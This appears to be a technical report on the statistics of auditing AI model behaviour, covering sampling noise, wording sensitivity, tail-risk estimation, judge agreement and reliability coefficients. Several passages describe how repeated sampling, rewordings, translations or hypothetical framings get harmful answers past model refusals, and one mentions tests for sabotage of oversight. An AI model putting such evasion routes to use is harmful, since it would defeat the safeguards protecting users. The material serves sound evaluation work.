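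They keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent can behave well 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. That reasoning sums up the fourth view, but their safety score doesn't fully reflect it. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, with weights of 0.25 for low severity and 1 for high. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with high-severity violations in 1%. Reporting the safety score separately doesn't help a reader tell these agents apart, but reporting the probability and average severity does.

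Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took a different approach and split a model's errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. An AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal would show bias, while one that fails unpredictably, as in industrial accidents, would show variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. They took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, software repair and questions about AI risk. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned or acted for longer. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and higher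 error-incoherence on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

For a behaviour that either happens or doesn't, error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, mostly reflects how rare the behaviour is. If a failure scores 1 and correct behaviour scores 0, a model that fails with probability $p$ has a mean squared error of $p$, a squared bias of $p^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$, so its error-incoherence is $1-p$. That is 90% for a model that helps with a crime one time in ten, and 99.9% for one that helps one time in a thousand. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) raises the related objection that a share doesn't measure the size of the error, and adds that a broken model which always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. In the comments, one of the "Hot Mess" researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had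 caused confusion, and said they had studied only how consistent a model's errors are from one sample to another.

The measure also depends on what counts as a repetition. If every repetition uses the same wording, error-incoherence is 99% for the model that fails at random and 0% for the one with a few bad wordings. If each repetition also draws a new wording, it is 99% for both. On the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues drew new worked examples for the prompt with each sample, so their variance includes some effect of the prompt. Someone who treats variation as behaviour still has to decide which variation to include, as does someone who averages over it.

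Their work provides one good argument for the fourth view. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, as expected in theory, but this is rarely possible for an agent that acts in the world. Once an agent has deleted the patient files, the user cannot average that run with nine better ones. Averaging therefore reduces the uncertainty in the audit without reducing the user's uncertainty about what the agent will do in a single run.

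### Spreads and worst cases are estimates too

Defenders of averaging can reply that this view is also subject to measurement error. An audit also has to estimate spread, flip rate and worst case from limited data, and some of them have no fixed value to estimate.

A flip rate depends on the number of samples as well as on the model. Suppose a model gives the less common of two answers to a prompt 5% of the time. The prompt will show a flip in 23% of tests with five samples and in 64% of tests with twenty. As the number of samples grows, the chance of a flip approaches 100% for every prompt on which the model is not perfectly consistent. Flip rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of samples.

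In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. With one greedy answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. The figure for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The ranking also changed, with Llama giving harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples.

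*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) concludes from similar tests that a few samples per prompt systematically underestimate the risk of failure in use. They do underestimate the share of prompts with at least one failure, but even one sample per prompt gives an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate of the average failure rate.

Errors by the judge also accumulate in worst-case measures. In BARC-Bench, the judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of transcripts. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe attempts, independently each time, a perfectly safe model will pass all five attempts on only 77% of tasks, not far above GPT-6 Astra's 72.7%. With 10,000 samples per prompt, a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would mark 63% of harmless prompts as dangerous. But another model in the same study as Llama, Olmo 3 7B, reached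 only 17.9%, which limits the false alarm rate to about 1 in 50,000. False alarms therefore can't explain most of Llama's 74%, unless the judge wrongly flagged Llama's responses more often than other models'.

Choosing the worst result from a set biases the estimated failure rate upward. If 20 wordings all have a true failure rate of 12% and an auditor samples each ten times, then in nine audits out of ten the worst wording will appear to fail at least 30% of the time. The auditor can check for this by testing that wording again with fresh samples, which here would bring the figure back to about 12%.

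A better target is the failure probability of each prompt, which doesn't change with the number of samples. It takes a great many ordinary samples to estimate a small one: after 100 samples without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Angell and colleagues get round this with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

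$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely as the target model to produce a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method can estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no failure at all. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside auditors of commercial models can't normally use it.

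Auditors can also define the risk from the worst prompt precisely. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a level of risk that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. This level rises with $n$, so they fit a curve to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but much less precise than the standard errors auditors attach to averages.

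### Decisions about averages and decisions about tails

An average is the right figure when harms add up over many uses, as they did for the hospital chain. The worst of 10,000 samples would be of little help to an insurer, who needs the average to set a premium, or to a developer, who needs it to check whether an update has changed how often a common fault occurs.

The average failure rate $\mu$ is enough to calculate even the chance of a single disaster, provided that every use draws a fresh wording and a fresh sample. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses is then $1-(1-\mu)^n$, however the failures are spread over the wordings. This is why the two models with a 1% failure rate both had a 63% chance of failing at least once. A developer who wants less than a 1% chance of any failure in a million varied conversations needs an average below about 1 in 100 million. No ordinary audit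 can measure a rate that low, and a few prompts may contribute most of it, so the developer would have to study the riskiest prompts to estimate the average.

The wordings with the highest failure rates matter when each use does not draw a new wording at random. A company that builds a product on one prompt template will use that template millions of times, so it needs to know what share of templates have an unacceptable failure rate. An attacker chooses the wording and can try again after a refusal, so deciding on safeguards against misuse requires the failure rates of the worst wordings an attacker could find and the chance of success over repeated attempts. How reliable a system must be also depends on human supervision. Princeton University's submission suggests that 90% accuracy may be acceptable in an assistant whose work a person checks, but inadequate in a system that acts alone.

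For decisions of this second kind, an audit should report the worst failure rate it found and how many wordings and samples it tried, because a longer search would probably have found a higher rate.

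## How much wording matters once sampling noise is removed

The more wording changes a model's behavior, the more the four views differ in practice. If rewording a scenario moves its failure rate by a fraction of a percentage point, an auditor who takes every sample in one wording gets nearly the same result as one who averages over fifty wordings. If it moves the rate by ten points, the choice of view can change the audit's conclusion. Published estimates of the effect range from almost nothing to 76 percentage points. Much of that disagreement comes from how researchers score answers and whether they separate the effect of wording from sampling noise.

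### Ten wordings that make no difference

In the earlier audit of 100 scenarios, the target model has an expected failure rate of 12%. An auditor runs each scenario once under each of ten versions of the instructions. Even if the wording has no effect, the ten failure rates will differ, because a single run of these fixed scenarios has a standard error of 2.6 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of ten draws from a bell curve averages 3.08 standard deviations, which is 7.9 points here. The auditor will typically see one wording at about 8% and another at about 16%, and may conclude that the model is very sensitive to phrasing. With 100 wordings, the average gap would be 12.9 points.

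The choice of test questions can also change which prompt ranks best. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts on five random subsets of the same test. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, with 200 questions per subset, a different prompt ranked first on each subset.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, cites a finding that trivial changes to a prompt, such as new option labels, can make models change their answers over 70% of the time. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the same model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. A model that guesses at random among four options would change its answer 75% of the time, even with an identical prompt.

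### Subtracting the noise

The remedy is the one Wang used for scenarios. Let $S^2$ be the observed variance between the average scores of the different wordings, with $N$ scenarios and $K$ samples of each scenario in each wording. On average, $S^2$ is the true variance between wordings plus the sampling variance of one wording's average, so the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\sigma_w^2 = S^2 - \frac{V_{\text{pred}}}{NK}.$$

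*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the same identity for the spread between test prompts. An auditor can estimate $V_{\text{pred}}$ by sampling each scenario twice with the same wording and taking half the average squared difference between the two samples.

Suppose the ten wordings in the example have a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Sampling noise accounts for 6.6 of the observed variance of 16, leaving 9.4 for wording, which is a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The 95% interval is wide, from about 1.0 to 6.8 points. Taking ten samples per scenario would narrow it to between 2.0 and 5.7 points, and only more wordings could narrow it much further. If the observed standard deviation had been 2.4 points, the estimated wording variance would be slightly negative, and the auditor would have no evidence of a wording effect.

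A simpler check compares the change in score after a rewording with the change between repeats of the original. It works only if the averages in both comparisons use the same numbers of runs. Suppose an auditor runs the original 20 times and each rewording four times, and a single run has standard deviation $\sigma$. If wording has no effect, the difference between the average scores for a rewording and the original has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1/4+1/20}$, or $0.55\sigma$. For two single runs of the original, the figure is $1.41\sigma$, so using them as the baseline would hide a real effect. Splitting the 20 runs into halves gives $0.45\sigma$, which would make rewordings with no effect look influential. Comparing four of the 20 runs with the other 16 gives $0.56\sigma$, which is close to the right baseline.

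When a change in wording shifts all models' scores equally, the shift cancels in a comparison, so the auditor needs to separate it from shifts specific to one model. The covariance of two models' scores across wordings estimates the variance of the shared shift, and it needs no correction for sampling noise because the two models' samples are independent. The variance of the difference between their scores reflects the model-specific shifts, but the auditor has to subtract both models' sampling variance from it.

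Rewording a prompt can change which scenarios a model fails without changing its average failure rate. If a rewording raises the failure probability by 0.3 in ten scenarios and lowers it by 0.3 in ten others, an overall rate of 12% stays at 12%. Many apparent contradictions between studies arise because some measure averages and others measure individual scenarios.

### Early studies and rigid scoring

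The largest published effects come from early work. According to *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that formatting choices alone could change accuracy by up to 76 points, and Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found that paraphrasing a task's instructions changed the ranking of models.

Such a swing can occur even if the model answers correctly every time. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. They scored the answers with older, rigid methods and with a judge model that checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. The rigid methods compare the probabilities of the answer options or search the output for an answer in a fixed format, so they can mark a correct answer wrong because of how the model expresses it.

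On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25 to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge scored the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Using a judge also raised the correlation between templates' rankings of four open-weight models from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the rigid method already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either kind of scoring.

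This is good evidence that scoring caused much of the instability in that kind of test, but some instability remained. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On 27% of the questions, the answers were correct under some templates and wrong under others, and on GPQA Diamond the figure was 48%. Average accuracy can therefore stay stable while many individual answers change.

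### Studies that repeat the prompt, and one that does not

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, removed sampling noise by brute force. They asked twelve models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 samples of each, at the providers' default settings. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas, and the researchers counted them. The variance of a single response split as follows, with the last figure for the number of ideas found by subtraction:

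| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Prompt and model together | 12.1% | 10.8% |

The 36.4% mixes the effect of wording with the effect of changing the strategy, because the published shares pool all ten prompts. Five of the prompts changed the strategy, for instance by giving the model a creative persona or telling it to avoid generic ideas. Only four made minor changes, such as a paraphrase or spelling errors.

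The table shows how much the missing repeats would have mattered. If a researcher had taken one response from one model for each of the ten prompts, the expected variance between the ten results for the number of ideas would be $4.2 + 10.8 + 33.7 = 48.7$, and sampling would account for 69% of it. For originality, sampling would account for only 18%. A study without repeats could therefore be roughly right about the effect of wording on originality but badly wrong about its effect on the number of ideas.

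In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues altered the questions of eight benchmarks with typing errors, extra characters, added context and paraphrases, and ran each version once. They define a model's *brittleness* as the share of the variance in right and wrong answers that occurs between versions of the same question. It was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They describe the prompt component of the variance as an upper bound, because a single run cannot separate the effect of a changed prompt from random variation.

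That bound can be very loose. In the 100-scenario audit, a model whose behaviour does not depend on wording has $V_{\text{pred}} = 0.066$ out of a total variance of 0.1056. With many wordings and one sample of each, its brittleness score would be 62%. Brittlebench's true figures are probably closer to the bound, at least for Claude, which ran at temperature zero. In Messing's MMLU study, which did repeat its prompts, sampling accounted for about twice as much of the variance as all the wording terms together.

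The changes in accuracy are more informative than the shares. For each kind of alteration, this table gives the largest drop that any version caused, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Model | Typing errors and spacing | Extra characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
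| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Taking the worst version in each group exaggerates the typical effect, for the same reason that the ten harmless wordings seemed to differ by eight points. Even so, paraphrases had little effect on any of these models except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues also report that a single alteration changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but a swap between two nearly tied models is enough to count as a change.

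### Judges compared with themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judge models 880 human-labeled items from existing datasets. Each model judged each item under two instructions that differed only in wording, and also under an exact repeat. To separate the effect of wording from sampling noise, they subtracted the rate of agreement between repeats from the rate of agreement between wordings.

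For a yes-or-no verdict, this subtraction has an exact meaning. Let a judge answer yes with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other. Averaging the agreement between repeats over both wordings and subtracting the agreement between wordings gives

$$\tfrac12\big[p^2+(1-p)^2+q^2+(1-q)^2\big]-\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2.$$

The loss of agreement is the squared difference between the two probabilities, averaged over items, and it excludes sampling noise. An auditor could apply the same formula to a target model's failures by taking two samples with each of two wordings.

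On average, rewording lowered judges' agreement by 18.1 points when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and by 5.7 points when they checked whether a statement was true. Agreement fell by 4.5 points when they chose the better of two responses and by 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. Only the average losses for rating coherence and checking truth clearly exceeded 2 points once the analysis allowed for similarities between judges from the same developer.

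The results for coherence ratings also show where the measure is hard to interpret:

| Judge | Agreement between repeats | Agreement between wordings | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 99.8% | 79.2% | −20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.6% | 73.6% | −18.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | −5.4 |

Wording could still affect DeepSeek substantially despite its small loss, because the measure squares the difference between a judge's probabilities of saying yes under the two wordings. A judge whose probability moves from 0.4 to 0.6 on every item loses only 4 points of agreement, while one that gives opposite verdicts on 6% of items and is otherwise perfectly consistent loses 6. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions when a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

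In an earlier version of their benchmark, one template reversed the meaning of yes and no, which inflated the disagreement for every judge. They withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark. Repeated sampling could not have revealed the fault, because it measures noise and cannot test whether two instructions have the same meaning.

### Refusals and safety decisions

JudgeSense concerns models that score answers. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar baseline to target models in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They gave five models 370 harmful requests in the original English and in four other forms: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Every model ran at temperature zero.

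The average rates of unsafe answers changed little. Of 20 comparisons with the original form, six were statistically significant, and most of those showed fewer unsafe answers. The only significant increase was for GPT-4o mini in Chinese, from 7.6 to 13.5%. But 5 to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. To see whether chance could explain this, Zhou and colleagues repeated the original requests five times with two of the models. None of the 370 requests got a newly unsafe answer, compared with 6.2 and 9.2% across the different forms.

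The baseline makes this stronger evidence than a raw count, but it applies only to temperature zero. At the models' normal settings, sampling would also cause some of the flips, as it did in Larsen's tests with a fixed prompt.

Testing at temperature zero can also make wording look more important than it is in actual use. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model complies with a request 45% of the time under one wording and 55% under another, and that the decision depends on a single token. Wording then accounts for 1% of the variance in its answers and sampling for 99%. At temperature zero, the model always refuses under the first wording and always complies under the second, so wording accounts for all of the variance. Repeating either prompt would show no noise, and the researcher would report a large, perfectly reproducible effect of wording, even though the rewording changed the probability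 of compliance by only ten points. The same caution applies to Hua and colleagues' templates and to Brittlebench's results for Claude.

Reading a model's probabilities directly avoids sampling noise. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked seven open-weight models whether images and their accompanying text were unsafe, using 15 wordings of the question. They recorded the probability that the first token was the "unsafe" label. For a given input, the standard deviation of this probability across wordings averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and dataset. That is large, since the standard deviation of a probability cannot be much above 0.5. Paraphrases that did not change the required output format accounted for 87% of the variance. Averaging the 15 probabilities usually gave better predictions than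 the best single wording, which supports treating wordings as a sample when the auditor has no reason to prefer one.

Changes to the answer labels can be more disruptive still. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested how language models moderate content, with option (A) for flagging a text and (B) for leaving it. In a side experiment with four small open-weight models and three benchmarks, Hu either paraphrased the policy or exchanged the two letters. The exchange reversed the main direction of error, from too many false alarms to too many misses or the other way round, in four of the twelve combinations. The paraphrase did so in one. These are three of the combinations, with the false-alarm rate first and the miss rate second:

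| Model and benchmark | Original | Letters exchanged | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, moral judgements | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% | 6% / 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, moral judgements | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safe requests that look harmful | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |

Random seeds can't explain changes of this size, because the error rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points across seeds. The paraphrase cut Llama's false alarms by 48 points without reversing the direction of its errors, so counting only reversals understates the paraphrase's effect.

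### Task, scoring, model and kind of change

These studies disagree partly because they changed prompts in different ways. Typing errors, extra characters and swapped labels tend to do more damage than a fluent paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase written by a language model may make a question easier, because it standardises the language. This is another reason to treat estimates from such paraphrases as lower bounds.

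The effect of wording also depends on the task. *p1* (2026), a study of how to improve prompts automatically, sampled 128 responses for each pair of system prompt and question and subtracted the response variance from the total. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the variance between system prompts was smaller than the variance between responses. IFBench, a test of following instructions, was more sensitive to the prompt. Rewording also reduced judges' agreement much more on five-point ratings than on choices between two passages, partly because a change from 3 to 4 counts as a full disagreement. When Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed the scale to two values, agreement still fell most for coherence. Behaviour audits often involve borderline decisions and graded scores, so they may resemble the coherence ratings more than the mathematics problems.

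Rigid scoring explains some of the most dramatic early results but few of the recent ones on safety. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a judge model marked the answers, and a person who marked a sample without seeing the model's labels largely agreed with it.

How a model's age affects its sensitivity to wording is less certain. In JudgeSense, rewording lowered agreement on coherence by 33 points for the old Llama 3 8B and by only 6 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but by 18 for Claude Opus 4.7, which is also recent. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that larger models within a family did not consistently do better. In Brittlebench, the typing errors and spacing changes lowered GPT-5's performance about as much as Llama 3.1 8B's.

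### The evidence on frontier models

Studies of the newest models mostly find that paraphrasing a prompt has little effect on average results. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) measured how much a safety instruction reduced a kind of unsafe answer from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on medical questions. The reduction was 29.4 points with the original instruction and 29.4 and 28.1 points with two paraphrases. Each figure comes from 160 pairs of answers and has a standard error of around 4 points, so the study rules out a large wording effect but not one of a few points. When the researchers sampled the same prompts five times at temperature 0.8, all five labels agreed in only 68% of cases, although the overall benefit persisted in every round.

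*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested how often models put the subject of a decision first. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 questions once, and two other models checked the rewrites and accepted 262. Across four target models, the rewrites caused no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour. Because each question had its own rewrite, independent effects would largely have cancelled in the average. If the rewrites had shifted results on individual questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 262 questions would typically have moved by 0.6 points. The result is reassuring about average rates when every scenario has its own phrasing, but it is weak evidence about individual scenarios or about instructions shared across a whole audit.

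The evidence from creative tasks is less clear. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how far a model's imagined alien creatures depart from familiar life, compared its usual prompt with five paraphrases, with ten responses to each paraphrase. One model averaged 5.16 with the usual prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the paraphrases. For sampling alone to produce a range that wide on average, single responses would need a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. *AlienBench* acknowledges that sampling noise may have contributed to the differences between its rankings of the models. One paraphrase also told the model that the creature had "evolved" on its planet, which arguably adds information.

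For frontier models, a careful paraphrase usually moves an average rate by between zero and about six points. The upper figure comes from a worst-of-three comparison on GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The effect on individual scenarios is probably larger, but the studies that measured it with a repeat baseline used older or smaller models. None of these studies reworded long conversations in which the target model uses tools, the kind Petri uses to test for sabotage of oversight. Long conversations give both sampling and wording more opportunities to change the outcome, so results from single questions may not apply to them.

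An audit of 100 scenarios in five wordings, with two samples of each version, would provide both variances the correction needs. But five wordings give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between wordings. Auditing ten target models, each with its own five wordings, would make the estimate more precise. If the true standard deviation between wordings were 3 points, the 95% interval would run from 2.2 to 4.1 points, provided that wording affects all ten models about equally strongly. The ten-model audit would take 10,000 conversations, about four times the 2,300 sessions in Anthropic's in-house audit.

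## What repeated runs of one model do to reliability coefficients

Psychologists usually give a test to hundreds of people, once or twice each, while an AI audit might run a thousand conversations with each of ten models. Psychologists summarise a test's quality with a reliability coefficient, the share of score variance that comes from real differences between test takers. AI researchers have begun to calculate these coefficients from a great many repeated runs of a handful of models, or only one. Coefficients calculated this way often measure something other than the quality of the audit.

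### Fifty runs are not fifty test takers

An auditor can estimate sampling error by running one model repeatedly, but can't calculate a reliability coefficient this way, because the coefficient's numerator is the variance between models. If the auditor runs the earlier 100-scenario audit fifty times on the model that fails 12% of the time, the fifty failure rates will have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. That is a good estimate of the sampling error, but the auditor would have to test other models to learn whether it is small compared with the differences between them.

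If an auditor treated fifty runs of one model as fifty separate test takers, the spread in their scores would be pure sampling noise.

Whether this mistake shows up in the coefficient depends on how the runs differ. A common coefficient for questions scored 0 or 1 is KR-20, the twentieth formula in a 1937 paper by Kuder and Richardson. (Cronbach's alpha extends it to other scores.) For $K$ questions,

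$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s_X^2}\right),$$

where $p_j$ is the share of test takers who score 1 on question $j$ and $s_X^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If the answers to different questions are unrelated, the total varies only as much as the single questions do together, and the result is zero. If some test takers do better across the board, the total varies more and the coefficient rises.

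Fifty independent runs of one model with one wording give a KR-20 of about zero. This is correct, since no run is truly better than another, but it doesn't show that the audit is poor. Suppose the auditor instead gives each run its own wording, and wordings shift the failure rate by a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance between runs is then 9 squared points from wording and 6.6 from sampling, so the coefficient is $9/15.6$, or 0.58. With ten samples per scenario, it rises to 0.93. An auditor could therefore report excellent reliability when the differences counted as real are effects of wording, which anyone who averages over wordings counts as error.

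Personas have the same effect. *LMLPA* (2024), a personality test for language models, gave GPT-4-Turbo 250 different system prompts and computed Cronbach's alpha with the prompts as respondents. A high alpha here means that the characters the model was told to play answered related questions consistently, which is useful for studying the characters. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which examines simulated survey respondents, deliberately measures the personas themselves and calculates the share of variance between them. Neither calculation shows how well a test would separate GPT-4-Turbo from other models.

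*Ask Which, Not How Good* shows how much such variants can inflate a coefficient. Its 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions scored by a judge model, 56% of the variance between systems came from the configurations. With unlimited questions, a single judge could reach a reliability of 0.60 with the 42 systems as test takers, but only 0.40 with the 14 models.

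Pooling the runs of several models is a subtler error. Twenty runs of each of five models produce 100 rows of data but only five test takers. *From Prompts to Constructs* notes that repeated answers in fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model, but warns that treating them as independent participants makes confidence intervals too narrow. If the five models' true failure rates have an estimated standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.4 to 11.5 points. Counting 100 test takers instead of five would shrink it to 3.5 to 4.6 points.

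### A standard error for a single model

The fifty runs are enough to compute a standard error without data from other models, but the auditor still has to choose the right standard error. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 16 models that each attempted 99 recent programming problems five times under each of two prompts. Pooling a model's 495 attempts under one prompt into a single proportion gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for performance on these 99.

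Repeated runs added little precision on new problems in the programming study. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model, because about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five attempts. The temperature was 0.3, and repeats would probably help more at higher temperatures. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs is to be able to estimate the variance components, for which two or three runs per problem are enough.

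They also work out how many repeats are worth buying. If a new problem costs $c_p$ to write and check, and one attempt costs $c_g$, the most precise use of a fixed budget is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{pred}}}{V_{\text{data}}}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

attempts per problem. With the variances of the 100-scenario audit, ten samples per scenario are the best choice when a new scenario costs 60 times as much as a conversation. That is plausible if experts write the scenarios and implausible if a model does.

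Some researchers instead report a single model's retest correlation across questions. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. For most models, the answers from different runs correlated highly. Such a correlation depends on how much the questions differ. In the 100-scenario audit, two single-sample runs of one model correlate at $0.0396/0.1056$, or 0.38. If the auditor adds 100 scenarios that the model always fails, the correlation rises to 0.87, although the model is no more consistent on the original scenarios.

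Shao and colleagues also tested for differences between models. They trained a classifier on four of the five runs and had it identify which model had produced the fifth. Using only the scored answers, it was right 81 to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. So the differences between these nine models are large compared with the variation between runs. When the classifier learned from one language and identified models in the other, its best accuracy was 78% in one direction and 73% in the other.

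### Peculiarity and luck

Repeats do more for a reliability coefficient once several models have taken the audit. Suppose one model fails the hospital scenario and the others pass. The model may have a particular weakness there, or it may have drawn an unlucky sample. The textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab separates the two by splitting the variance of a single result into four parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{scenario}} + V_{\text{interaction}} + V_{\text{residual}}.$$

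Let $P_{ts}$ be the probability that model $t$ fails scenario $s$. $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance of the models' average failure probabilities, and $V_{\text{scenario}}$ is the variance of the scenarios' averages. $V_{\text{interaction}}$ is the variance in $P_{ts}$ that these averages don't explain, as when one model is unusually weak in one scenario. $V_{\text{residual}}$ is the average of $P_{ts}(1-P_{ts})$, the variance due to chance between repeated runs of one model on one scenario.

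With one sample per model and scenario, each cell contains only a 0 or a 1, so the last two parts can't be separated. Two hypothetical groups of models illustrate the problem. In the first, every model has a 30% chance of failing each of the 100 scenarios on any run. In the second, each model always fails certain scenarios and never fails the rest, and each scenario has an independent 30% chance of being one that a given model always fails.

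With one sample per cell, the two groups' grids look alike, with ones scattered at random over about 30% of the cells. The models' averages have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points in both groups. That spread is entirely due to chance in the first group, so the reliability of the ranking on these scenarios is 0, while in the second group it entirely reflects real differences between the models, so the reliability is 1. Taking a second sample of each cell distinguishes the groups, because the two samples will agree 58% of the time in the first group and always in the second.

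KR-20 is about zero for both groups because every model in this example fails 30% of the time across all possible scenarios. KR-20 treats the tested scenarios as a sample from that larger set, so it counts a model's peculiarities as error along with luck. An auditor generalizing to the larger set doesn't need to separate the two and can estimate the total error from one run per scenario. Repeated runs are essential when the claim is about the scenarios tested.

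### The same audit at 0.96 and at 0.18

The *generalizability coefficient* is the version of reliability that lets an auditor choose which sources of variation count as error. For a ranking of models on fixed scenarios, it is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{V} + \dfrac{V_{\text{pred}}}{NVK}},$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of the models' true failure rates on these scenarios and $\sigma_{mw}^2$ is the variance of the shifts that a wording causes in one model but not in others. $N$, $V$ and $K$ are the numbers of scenarios, wordings and samples, as before. Shifts shared by all models drop out.

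Suppose the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, and sampling noise is the same as in the 100-scenario audit. With one sample per scenario, the reliability is $16/(16+6.6)$, or 0.71. With ten samples per scenario, it rises to $16/(16+0.66)$, or 0.96, which most psychologists would consider excellent.

That figure leaves out wording. If the model-specific wording effect is 2 points and the audit uses one wording, the error variance grows by 4, and the reliability with ten samples is 0.77. If the models also differ by only 1 point, as successive versions of a good model might, it is 0.18:

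| Design | Standard error (points) | Reliability if models differ by 4 points | Reliability if they differ by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample, ignoring wording | 2.6 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 10 samples, ignoring wording | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
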